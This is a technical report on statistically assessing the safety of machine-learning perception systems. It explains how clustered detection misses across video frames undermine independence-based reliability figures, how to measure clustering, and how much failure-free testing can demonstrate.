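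He lists ten requirements. Two concern the sign as a whole. The probability of missing it must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability of detecting it must be at least 0.9998. Two others describe the confirmation rule. Most of the rest concern single frames, and one of these requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing. The detector for which 1 per cent of signs are hard meets the requirements for single frames and the confirmation rule, but fails both requirements for the whole sign.

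The defence therefore works if verifiers test whole encounters with many different signs and count how many signs the system misses. The per-frame miss rate is then a target for the developers, who need a number to work towards before the first complete system exists, and it adds nothing to the safety case. But the per-frame requirement is much easier to check. A few thousand labelled images are enough to estimate a miss rate near 0.1, whereas checking a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 signs takes thousands of separate signs. A developer short of time may check only the frames and infer the miss rate for signs, which is the inference that Pai forbids.

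A further requirement limits the share of misses in a set of 12 frames to 0.187, the binomial average plus one standard deviation, but it is not a usable test for clustering. If it applies to each sign, it allows at most two misses, which is too strict because even a detector with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 has three or more for 11 per cent of signs. If it applies to the average over all signs, it is looser than the limit of 0.1 and so rules out no additional detectors.

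Besides presenting the assumption as a convenient way to set targets, Pai claims that requirements derived from random behaviour describe the "tolerable worst-case", and that any systematic behaviour that meets them will also meet the safety objective. He reasons that the best possible detector is right about every input, the worst is consistently wrong, and random behaviour lies between the two.

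This does not follow. Detectors should be compared at the same miss rate, and random misses are then close to the best case. A detector that is wrong about everything is worse than one with random misses, but its miss rate is 1, so it also fails the requirement per frame. The detector that never sees 10 per cent of signs is entirely systematic, has a miss rate of 0.1 and exceeds the objective by a factor of 500. Pai's conclusion is true only if "the requirements" include the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole sign, which makes it a tautology. He is also wrong that the frame requirement meets the objective "by construction", because the construction assumes that misses in different frames are independent.

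Clustering does not always increase the number of missed signs. A detector that missed 60 per cent of frames would miss 67 per cent of signs if its misses were independent, but only 60 per cent if they were fully clustered. But nobody would propose such a detector for a safety function. At the low miss rates a safety function needs, the confirmation rule removes nearly all the harm from scattered misses, but it does not help when the detector cannot recognise a sign.

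### Failure regions and trajectories

Engineers found the same pattern in ordinary software decades ago. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, examined 30 known defects in two Fortran programs that different teams had written to shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings became dangerous. He started from a set of input values on which a program failed, varied two of the values at a time, and plotted where else it failed. In all 30 cases the failures filled contiguous regions, which he called "blobs", although many were angular and elongated.

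One reason is that if a programmer puts the boundary between two calculations in the wrong place, the program fails on every input between the wrong boundary and the right one. Another is that many of the defects depended on only one or two input variables. Changing the other variables made no difference, so the failure region stretched across their whole range.

A reactor's temperature and pressure change gradually, like the view from a moving car, so a trajectory of inputs that enters a failure region usually stays there for a while. In earlier tests, when Bishop drew each input independently from the whole range, the chance of a failure stayed constant over time. When he instead moved each input a small random step from the last, the average failure rate was almost the same, but the chance of another failure was highest just after the program recovered, because its inputs were still close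 to the failure region, and then fell.

The average failure rate λ depends only on the ratio between the mean length of a run of failures, t_F, and the mean length of a run of successes, t_S:

λ = t_F ÷ (t_F + t_S).

One failure after every 9 successes gives λ = 0.1, and so do 10 failures after every 90 successes. If the inputs change half as fast, runs of successes and runs of failures both become twice as long, so λ stays the same. In one of Bishop's simulations, a defect filled 10 per cent of the input space and the input moved by at most 3 per cent of its range per cycle. The program ran for more than 100 cycles on average between failures, compared with the 9 expected if the inputs had been unrelated. Since λ was still about 0.1, a run of failures must have lasted more than 11 cycles on average. For the sign detector, 11 misses in a row would mean a missed sign, even with a miss rate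 exactly at the level the requirement permits.

The kind of condition that changes during an encounter matters as much as the speed of the change. As the airplane rolls towards a sign, the sign grows larger in the picture and its angle shifts. If the network fails only at a certain angle, the airplane leaves the failure region after a few frames, and the confirmation rule can make up for the missed frames. The faded paint and the low sun do not change in 1.2 seconds, so if they cause the failure, the trajectory stays inside the failure region from the first frame to the last.

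Bishop's programs were small and had a simple task, and he notes that many of the defects were large and were found during development, so they may differ from those that survive in finished software. An image supplies far more inputs than a reactor's instruments do, and a neural network has no boundaries that a programmer put in the wrong place. Its failure regions may have holes, so a single lucky detection could interrupt a long run of misses. The argument from trajectories gives good reason to expect clustering in a classifier, but the strength of that clustering has to be measured from recordings of the actual system.

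The frames in such recordings need to stay in order. Bishop suggested testing with larger steps than occur in practice to save time, because the program then reaches its failure regions sooner. He proposed this for systems such as an unstable aircraft, in which a few failed cycles are fatal and only the time until the first failure matters. With a confirmation rule that tolerates 6 misses out of 12, however, the outcome depends on the length of each run of misses, which can't be recovered from frames that were shuffled or taken far apart.

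### Short bursts and long bursts

The sign detector's confirmation rule tolerates 6 misses because a warning half a second later is still in time. Most machines have some tolerance of this kind. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues consider control programs that read their sensors, calculate and act in an endless cycle. The controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, so they argue that engineers have to define its failure over successive cycles rather than a single one. They also expect successive errors to be positively correlated, mainly because the inputs follow a trajectory.

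The same number of errors can be harmless when scattered and dangerous in long bursts, as with the 108 misses in an hour of driving.

In *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) built a model that includes both dependence between the inputs of successive cycles and the possibility that several failures, each harmless alone, may together end the mission. They write that the usual assumption of independence is "often false" and can lead to results far from the program's real behaviour. But somebody has to supply the parameters of such models. *Dependability of iterative software* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1995) therefore describes a later version that starts from quantities testers can usually obtain: the long-run probabilities that a cycle ends in success, benign failure or catastrophic failure, and probabilities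 that express the correlation. In *Modelling the effects of input correlation in iterative software* (1997), they report that the model is robust to imprecision in these values.

For the sign detector, we therefore need both the miss rate of 0.1 and a figure for how misses follow one another.

Miller (1993), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, faced the same problem while planning a NASA experiment on the control software of an imaginary planetary lander. A landing took about 2,000 frames (here, cycles of the control program). A well-designed lander has what he calls "inertia" and should be able to fly through a single bad frame without crashing, so Miller wanted the experimenters to record how long each burst of failures lasted, not only that a failure had occurred.

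He also pointed out that a control program's output influences its next inputs, which does not happen with recorded data. A lander that fires its engine at the wrong moment is soon in a position that a correct program would never have reached, and the software then has to handle inputs outside its normal operational profile. This makes it hard even to say what the reliability of a single frame is. Miller's alternative was to measure the proportion of whole missions that succeeded.

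If a car misses a pedestrian and does not slow down, its next frames show the pedestrian closer, and approaching faster, than if it had braked. A recording from a test car with a human driver contains none of those frames, because the human braked. The miss rate in such a recording is therefore the rate for encounters in which the driver braked.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

If failure depends on sequences of errors, a safety case has to state which sequences are dangerous. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal way to do this for automated cars. It defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving scenario in which a certain wrong action would lead to a crash, together with the set of all sequences of perception errors that would cause that action in the scenario. For example, an automated car may be waiting to turn left while another car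 approaches. Missing the approaching car in a single frame is harmless, but missing it in enough frames will make the automated car turn.

The probability of a crash from one such pattern is again the product of r, m and d, with the scenario in place of the encounter and a dangerous sequence of errors in place of the missed encounter. Salay and colleagues split m further by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as rain, lighting or the surface of the other car. For each condition, they need a formula, which they call a linking expression, to convert error rates per frame into the probability of a dangerous sequence.

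The problem of dependence lies entirely in the linking expression. Salay and colleagues argue that errors in successive frames can count as independent if rain disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, but not if the car's reflective surface causes them, since the same surface is there in every frame. Errors caused by rain may be dependent too. Individual drops come and go, but a downpour lasts longer than an encounter, and a detector that copes with drizzle may fail throughout the downpour.

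Salay and colleagues use the example of a stopped car ahead. PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, processes 10 frames per second, and a tracking program drops an object after 9 consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they found that at 40 km/h the approaching car can stop braking for just under half a second, or 5 frames, and still avoid a crash. Fewer than 9 + 5 = 14 misses therefore cannot cause a crash. Braking comfortably from 40 km/h takes at most 55 frames, so they calculate the binomial probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

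| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit used in the calculation | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit for the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the products gives m = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. Almost nine tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better there than in ordinary ones. Most of the result reflects a shortage of data, because with only 67 frames the upper limit had to be much higher than the measured rate, and the binomial formula magnified the difference.

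To calculate the hazard rate, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, an intersection every 500 metres, and a crash whenever the dangerous pattern occurs. Their final figure, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, is a probability per frame. A reviewer who took it for an hourly rate would understate the rate by a factor of 36,000, the number of frames in an hour. The hourly rate is about 8 × 10⁻³, or one crash in roughly 125 hours. The formula with r, m and d gives the same result, since the car passes 80 intersections an hour at 40 km/h, and 80 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ = 8 × 10⁻³. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so this is not an estimate of how often such a car would crash in practice.

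However, the calculation is optimistic because both probabilities in the table assume that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues admit that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it, so they suggest a separate linking expression for such cars. If one stopped car in 10,000 is of a kind that PointPillars never detects, those cars add 10⁻⁴ to m and double the result, but raise the measured miss rate only from 5.20 to 5.21 per cent.

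The caution elsewhere in the calculation does not make up for this either. Counting any 14 misses as dangerous is very cautious if misses are independent, because the tracking program drops a car only after 9 in a row. At a miss rate of 0.067, the probability of a run of 9 somewhere in 55 frames is about 10⁻⁹, roughly 10,000 times lower than the figure in the table. But if the detector misses a car in every frame, both probabilities are 1, and counting any 14 misses provides no safety margin.

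The method does not require the binomial formula. A developer can keep the scenarios and patterns and replace the linking expression with a count of the recorded encounters that contained a dangerous sequence. But converting a per-frame miss rate into a probability for sequences requires some statement about how misses in different frames depend on each other. A safety case that uses the method should give the linking expression for each condition and the evidence for that expression.

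### An experiment with lasting errors

The examples above are all calculations, but Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of persistence in a simulator by feeding false information to the program that steers an automated car. The car had to cross a road with no traffic lights, where five other vehicles had the right of way. In each cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds, the program received the other vehicles' positions and searched for a gap in the traffic.

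The experimenters injected six kinds of error, including vehicles missing from the data, vehicles that did not exist, blind regions, shifted positions and delays. Each kind had an intermittent and a permanent form. For intermittent errors, the simulator drew at random in every cycle whether the error occurred. For permanent errors, it drew once at the start of the run, and the error either lasted the whole run or never appeared. Both forms used the same probabilities, from 1 to 50 per cent, so on average the error was present in the same share of cycles and only the clustering differed.

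| | Odds of a collision relative to runs without injected errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent errors | 2.34 | 1.83 to 3.01 |
| Permanent errors | 3.86 | 3.08 to 4.87 |

Permanent errors raised the odds of a collision about 1.65 times as much as intermittent ones, even though only 18 per cent of the runs testing permanent errors, averaged over the five probabilities, contained an error.

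The factor of 1.65 is not comparable with the factor of 200 for runway signs. The simulated car had a simple control program, and Nascimento and colleagues do not describe any confirmation rule or tracking that would have filtered out brief errors. Without such a filter, scattered errors also do harm, so clustering adds less. Many of the injected errors were also very frequent, and a vehicle missing from half of all cycles is a serious problem whatever order the misses come in. The published odds for persistence combine all six kinds of error, so they do not show how much clustering matters for missed objects alone.

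The comparison with the runs without injected errors also needs care. Nascimento and colleagues measured how close the car came to the nearest vehicle, which averaged 8.62 metres without injection. The distance was 1.62 metres shorter with an error probability of 1 per cent and 1.77 metres shorter with 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, 99 in 100 of the runs with "permanent" errors should have contained no error, so the errors themselves can't easily explain such a large effect. Something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. This would affect both figures in the table but have much less effect on their ratio, because injection was switched on for both kinds of error. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred, especially for permanent errors of low probability.

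They ran 18,356 simulations, all at this one intersection, and warn that the size of the effects applies only to the scenario and software they tested. A developer cannot use 1.65, or any other factor from the experiment, to correct a binomial calculation for a different system.

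## Measuring how strongly errors cluster

If test recordings contain misses, developers can measure the dependence between those misses, which the binomial formula leaves out. They need the frames in their original order, a label for every relevant object, and a record of the scene, drive and place each frame came from.

### Choosing the independent unit

An interval for an error rate depends on the number of independent observations, so the developers first have to decide what counts as one observation.

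| Unit | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Largest count, no grouping needed | Neighbouring frames show the same object in the same light |
| Object track (all frames of one object) | Close to an encounter, and so to m | Objects in one scene share light, weather and road |
| Scene (one continuous recording, often about 20 seconds) | Many datasets come divided into scenes | Scenes from one drive share the vehicle, the day and the weather |
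| Drive | Covers dependence through weather and time of day | Far fewer units, and several drives may follow one route |
| Site | Suits claims about places the system has never seen | Often only a handful |

The right unit also depends on the claim. A train that runs on only one line will operate on new days but not at new sites, so drives on different days may serve as units. A car sold nationwide will drive on streets that no test vehicle has visited. For a claim about failure rates nationwide, a million frames from three towns are three observations of how the detector performs in a new town.

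The choice of unit can decide whether a test reaches a verdict. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examined a lidar-based car detector on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI. They tested whether a limit on false detections that held under one condition, such as clear weather, also held under another, such as rain. They reached a verdict in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted whole recorded sequences. They argue that dependence between frames requires counting by sequence, and even that may overstate the number of independent units, because some nuScenes scenes come from the same drive.

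### Misses that follow misses

A quick check compares the overall miss rate p with the repeat-failure probability f, the chance that an object missed in one frame is also missed in the next. To estimate f, testers take every miss for which the same object has a labelled next frame, and calculate the fraction of those next frames that are also misses. If misses are independent, f is about equal to p.

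Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, built a reliability model on this comparison. A program fails with probability a after a success and with probability f after a failure. Its overall failure probability is then

p = a ÷ (a + 1 − f),

and a run of consecutive failures has an average length of 1 ÷ (1 − f).

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, then looked for such dependence in real programs, including Indent, which tidies the layout of C code. They ran 152 tests on it in the order its developers had listed them, and 27 failed. The next test also failed after 11 of the 27 failures (f = 0.41), but the next test failed after only 16 of 123 successes (a = 0.13). If failures were independent, about 5 of the 27 would have been followed by another failure.

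For the compiler GCC, the chance of failure depended on more than the previous result. The next test failed with probability 0.04 after three successes and 0.68 after three failures. A third program, an interpreter called Space, came with 10,000 randomly generated tests, and on these its failures looked independent. Other researchers had added 3,555 tests to exercise particular parts of the code. On those, a version with five faults failed in long unbroken runs that no model using up to three previous results could fit.

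When Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill shuffled the tests, they could no longer detect the dependence in Indent and GCC. Each test gave the same result in any order, so the dependence came from the order of the inputs, probably because similar tests were next to each other. Shuffling a classifier's frames would hide its clustering in the same way.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence is optimistic when failures cluster. For the mean time between failures, this is true only if the analyst uses a, the failure probability after a success, for every run. With the Indent figures, that analyst expects a failure every 7.7 runs on average, while the program fails every 5.6. An analyst who uses the overall share of runs that fail gets this mean right however strongly the failures cluster, but underestimates how unevenly they are spread.

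The confirmation rule depends on whole runs of misses, so testers should also plot how many runs last at least 1, 2, 3 and more frames. On a logarithmic scale, independent misses give a straight line that falls by a factor of p with each additional frame. In Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi's model, the line is also straight but falls only by a factor of f. A line that flattens towards the right suggests that the detector never recognises some objects. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event cameras, reports a simpler figure, the longest run of misses for each target. If a run reaches the start or end of a recording, its full length is unknown, so testers should mark the observed length as a minimum.

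The value of f also depends on the time between labelled frames. In nuScenes, annotators labelled two frames per second, so two consecutive misses are half a second apart. A camera running at 30 frames per second would have taken 14 frames in between. An f measured from these labels is therefore not valid in a safety case for a confirmation rule that counts every camera frame.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

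The repeat-failure probability describes neighbouring frames. To find out how much a whole test is worth, developers need the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the variance in the results that lies between scenes:

ρ = variance between scenes ÷ (variance between scenes + variance within scenes).

ρ is 0 if every scene has the same miss rate, and 1 if the detector misses either all frames of a scene or none. At low miss rates, if you pick a missed frame at random and then another frame from the same scene, the chance that the second frame is also a miss is approximately ρ.

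The effect of clustering on a test's precision can be worked out in three steps. This report writes b for the number of frames per scene, instead of the statisticians' usual m, because m here is the probability of a missed encounter.

1. Score each miss as 1 and each correct frame as 0. The variance of one frame is p(1 − p), and the covariance of two frames from the same scene is ρp(1 − p).
2. The total for a scene contains b variances and b(b − 1) covariances, so its variance is b × p(1 − p) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ].
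3. If scenes are independent, their variances add up. Dividing by the square of the total number of frames N gives the variance of the measured miss rate, p(1 − p) ÷ N × [1 + (b − 1)ρ].

If the frames were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p) ÷ N. The factor 1 + (b − 1)ρ is called the design effect, a term that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be as informative. The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect.

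Take 1,000,000 frames in 2,000 scenes, or 500 frames per scene, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.3 = 150.7, and the test is worth 1,000,000 ÷ 150.7, or about 6,600 independent frames. Labelling fewer frames in the same 2,000 scenes would lose surprisingly little:

| Labelled frames per scene | Frames in total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
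| 5 | 10,000 | 2.2 | 4,545 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 15.7 | 6,369 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 150.7 | 6,636 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 6,667 |

A single scene counts as at most 1 ÷ ρ independent frames, here 3.3, no matter how many of its frames are labeled. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for people's ratings of chatbot answers. A team labeling 100,000 frames should therefore spread them over more scenes. Five frames from each of 20,000 scenes would count as about 45,000 independent frames, seven times as many as 50 frames from each of 2,000 scenes.

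To estimate ρ, developers calculate the miss rate of each scene and the variance V of these rates. The design effect is V × b ÷ [p(1 − p)], and subtracting 1 and dividing by b − 1 gives ρ. If scenes differ in length, the average length is often used for b, but this can overstate the effective sample size. Suppose 1,000 scenes have 100 frames each and 1,000 have 900. The average is still 500, but most frames come from long scenes. The exact formula replaces the average with the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which is 820. With ρ = 0.3, using 820 instead of 500 lowers the effective sample size from 6,600 to about 4,050.

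### A thousand misses in four scenes

Now suppose that the detector misses 1,000 of the million frames, and that all the misses are in 4 of the 2,000 scenes, 250 in each. An engineer who treats the frames as independent calculates a 95 per cent interval of

0.001 ± 1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.001 ± 0.00006,

or 0.94 to 1.06 misses per 1,000 frames. This looks like a precise measurement. But the share of scenes with failures is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2 per cent, and the exact binomial interval for it runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. The upper end is more than nine times the lower.

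If each scene contains one encounter and the misses in the four scenes make the system act too late, these percentages are also the range for m. Such a detector's miss rate per frame would be a hundredth of the runway-sign detector's limit of 0.1. But even the low end of the range for m is more than twice the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that the safety objective allows per sign.

The four scenes give ρ = 0.5 and a design effect of about 250, so the million frames provide as much information as about 4,000 independent ones. The order of the misses within a scene affects f but not ρ. If the 250 misses in each scene are consecutive, f is 0.996. If misses and detections alternate, f is 0, and a rule of 6 detections in 12 frames would confirm the object every time. Conversely, bursts averaging 10 misses, scattered across all scenes at the same rate, give f = 0.9 but a ρ of only about 0.04. A safety case therefore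 needs f and the run lengths to judge the confirmation rule, and ρ to judge how much the test can prove.

### Intervals that respect clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors avoid the need to estimate ρ separately. For each scene, the engineer subtracts the expected number of misses from the actual number and squares the difference. The square root of the sum over all scenes, divided by the number of frames, is the standard error. In the example the expected number is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 misses per scene, so the standard error is

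√(4 × 249.5² + 1,996 × 0.5²) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005.

The interval is now 0.02 to 1.98 misses per 1,000 frames, 16 times as wide as before. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies the method to tests of language models, describes the method as a sliding scale. If all results in a cluster agree, the cluster counts as one observation, and if the results are unrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

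The other common method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole scenes. A computer draws 2,000 scenes at random from the 2,000 in the test, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and calculates the miss rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The method suits measures that have no simple formula for their standard error. *CGOcc* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 resamples of 150 driving scenes to compare two versions of a perception model. Both versions get the same scenes in each resample, so neither gets an easier set.

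Resampling at several levels of grouping can also help with the choice of unit. For a classifier, an interval that widens markedly from scenes to drives suggests that scenes are too small a unit. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a test of video models in which many trials share the same footage, resamples at several levels. It also checks the program by resampling single trials, which must reproduce the ordinary interval, and did, at ±0.0053.

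Both methods become unreliable when few scenes contain failures. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the expected number of failing scenes per 2,000, assuming that every failing scene has the same number of misses.

| Failing scenes found | Cluster-robust standard error | Resampling of scenes | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 1 to 8 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
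| 20 | 11.3 to 28.7 | 12 to 29 | 12.2 to 30.8 |

The choice of method hardly matters with 20 failing scenes, but with 4, the upper limits from the first two methods are more than a fifth too low, and a safety case relies on the upper limit. Resampling also cannot produce a scene worse than those in the test, so if the four scenes were mild examples, more repetitions would not reveal it. With so few failures, the exact interval for failing scenes is safer to report.

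Some engineers put the effective sample size into a binomial formula instead. In the example, 4,000 effective frames with 4 effective misses give 0.27 to 2.56 misses per 1,000 frames, which agrees with the exact interval for scenes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model as the principled alternative. This model gives each cluster its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Engineers still have to estimate the shape of that distribution from the failing scenes, so the model cannot make up for having only four.

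### How the check can mislead

Developers sometimes keep only every hundredth frame and treat the remaining frames as independent. This removes many near-identical frames, and with five frames per scene the design effect at ρ = 0.3 is only 2.2. But thinning does not reduce dependence between scenes. Suppose the 2,000 scenes come from 50 drives of 40 scenes each, and the correlation between scenes of the same drive is 0.1. Even with one frame per scene, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 2,000 frames give about as much information as 400 independent frames.

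Grouping by drive does not solve the problem either if the failures share a kind of object. If all four failing scenes show a low, empty trailer, they may come from four towns in four different months and still share one cause, though the failures would look independent across scenes, drives and sites. The failure rate in use would then depend on how many such trailers the system encounters, and a test with few of them gives little information about that rate, however many frames it contains.

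A test with few failures gives only a very rough estimate of ρ. Suppose the 1,000 misses were split 500, 300, 150 and 50 between the four scenes instead of equally. The estimate of ρ would be 0.73 instead of 0.5, and without the worst scene it would be 0.46. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 per person, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments at ρ = 0.6. Because ρ is rarely known precisely, the guide recommends treating the number of clusters as the main sample size. For the driving test, this means counting 2,000 observations instead of 6,600, which is cautious as long as the scenes are independent.

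An estimate of ρ can also be too high when it pools groups with different error rates. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of frames by day and 18 per cent by night, independently within each group, and half the scenes are night scenes. Pooling them gives ρ = 0.07 and, with 500 frames per scene, a design effect of about 36. If the testers drew scenes at random, this design effect is correct, because the share of night scenes could have been different. If they fixed the numbers of day and night scenes in advance, they should calculate the design effect within each group, where it is 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this distortion in language models that judge answers. Two models seemed to have much more strongly correlated errors than the others until the analysis separated right answers from wrong ones.

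### Measurements on object detectors

Engineers who build tracking programs have long known that detectors lose the same object repeatedly. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a car in KITTI that a detector loses for three steps. With illustrative rates, a tracker that treats misses as independent, at 5 per cent, would calculate a probability of 0.11 that the car still exists, while one that allows for lasting misses would calculate 0.875. When Motro and Ghosh built lasting misses into their own tracker, its accuracy score with a strong detector rose only from 86.4 to 86.6. They suggest that the tracker already accounted for hidden objects, so few unexpected misses remained.

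*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate the equivalents of a and f from labelled recordings. The method divides the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, distinguishes four levels of visibility, and counts the changes between "detected" and "missed" in each combination. Many combinations have little data, so the estimates also draw on neighbouring zones. A developer can use the same procedure to find where misses persist.

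More recent evidence is mostly indirect. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, on nuScenes. The detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car in 918 of 6,019 test frames. They trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activity. The monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it recognised current ones (0.687 and 0.692 respectively, where 0.5 is chance). They note that persistent errors may contribute to this.

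Their data also allow a rough check of clustering. CenterPoint had misses in 13.5 per cent of 22,507 frames from 560 scenes and in 16.4 per cent of 5,623 frames from another 140 scenes. If frames were independent and the scenes had been split at random, the difference would be more than five standard errors, which is practically impossible by chance. With about 40 frames per scene and ρ = 0.3, it would be 1.5 standard errors, which is ordinary. This does not establish that ρ is 0.3, and the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

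None of these studies reports a value of ρ for misses, and Patel and Jung leave estimating the dependence between frames to future work.

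## What a test without failures can show

Developers need misses to calculate f or ρ, but a detector close to meeting a strict target may finish its test without any. Such a test still puts an upper limit on the failure probability. The limit depends on the number of test cases and on how strongly their results depend on each other.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the results are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. The limit follows in three steps:

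1. Choose α, the acceptable chance that a system worse than the limit passes every test anyway. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05.
2. Set the chance of passing equal to α, so exp(−np) = α.
3. Solve for p, which gives p = −ln(α) ÷ n.

At 95 per cent confidence, n tests without failure support a claim that p is below about 3/n, since −ln(0.05) is 2.996. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. A test can be a demand, an encounter or an hour of operation, depending on the claim.

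| System | Target | Needed without failure, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway-sign detector | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 signs | 23,000 signs |
| Reactor protection system | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Obstacle detector for freight trains | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter | 2.5 million encounters | 3.8 million encounters |
| Aircraft system whose failure is catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

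The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system whose p is above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that p is below the limit need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible a low p was before the test.

A system that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail this kind of test. At p = 10⁻⁴, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure, while a system ten times better has a 74 per cent chance. If one failure occurs and the developers leave the system unchanged, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, so they need about 47,000 demands in total.

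### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that exactly met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

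Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine an assessor's beliefs before a test with the test results. They showed that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a chance of

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the assessor needs to have seen a billion hours.

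An assessor with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that needs a median time to failure of a million hours and is tested for 1,000 hours. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the assessor essentially has to believe that it does before the test starts.

A good record of earlier projects is a weak basis for such a belief. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n earlier projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the method, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, so the new system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the earlier ones.

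Developers usually repair a system after each failure and test it again, but the returns from this can diminish. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in six programs, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over a series of repairs. If the trend continued, its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a command and control system too. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate at that point.

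A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network may change its answer to any picture, so a developer who retrains after a failure should start counting tests again from zero.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. They calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system that just meets their target, if each test takes a tenth of a second. It would take 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 1.3 years for one that receives an input every day. They warn that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and that testers also need time to check each answer.

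The freight-train detector resembles these slow systems if we count encounters instead of frames. If each recording lasts 10 seconds, 300 computers could replay 2.5 million encounters in about a day. Collecting the recordings is harder, because a thousand trains with two encounters a day each would need almost three and a half years, and somebody would have to establish what was on the track in each recording.

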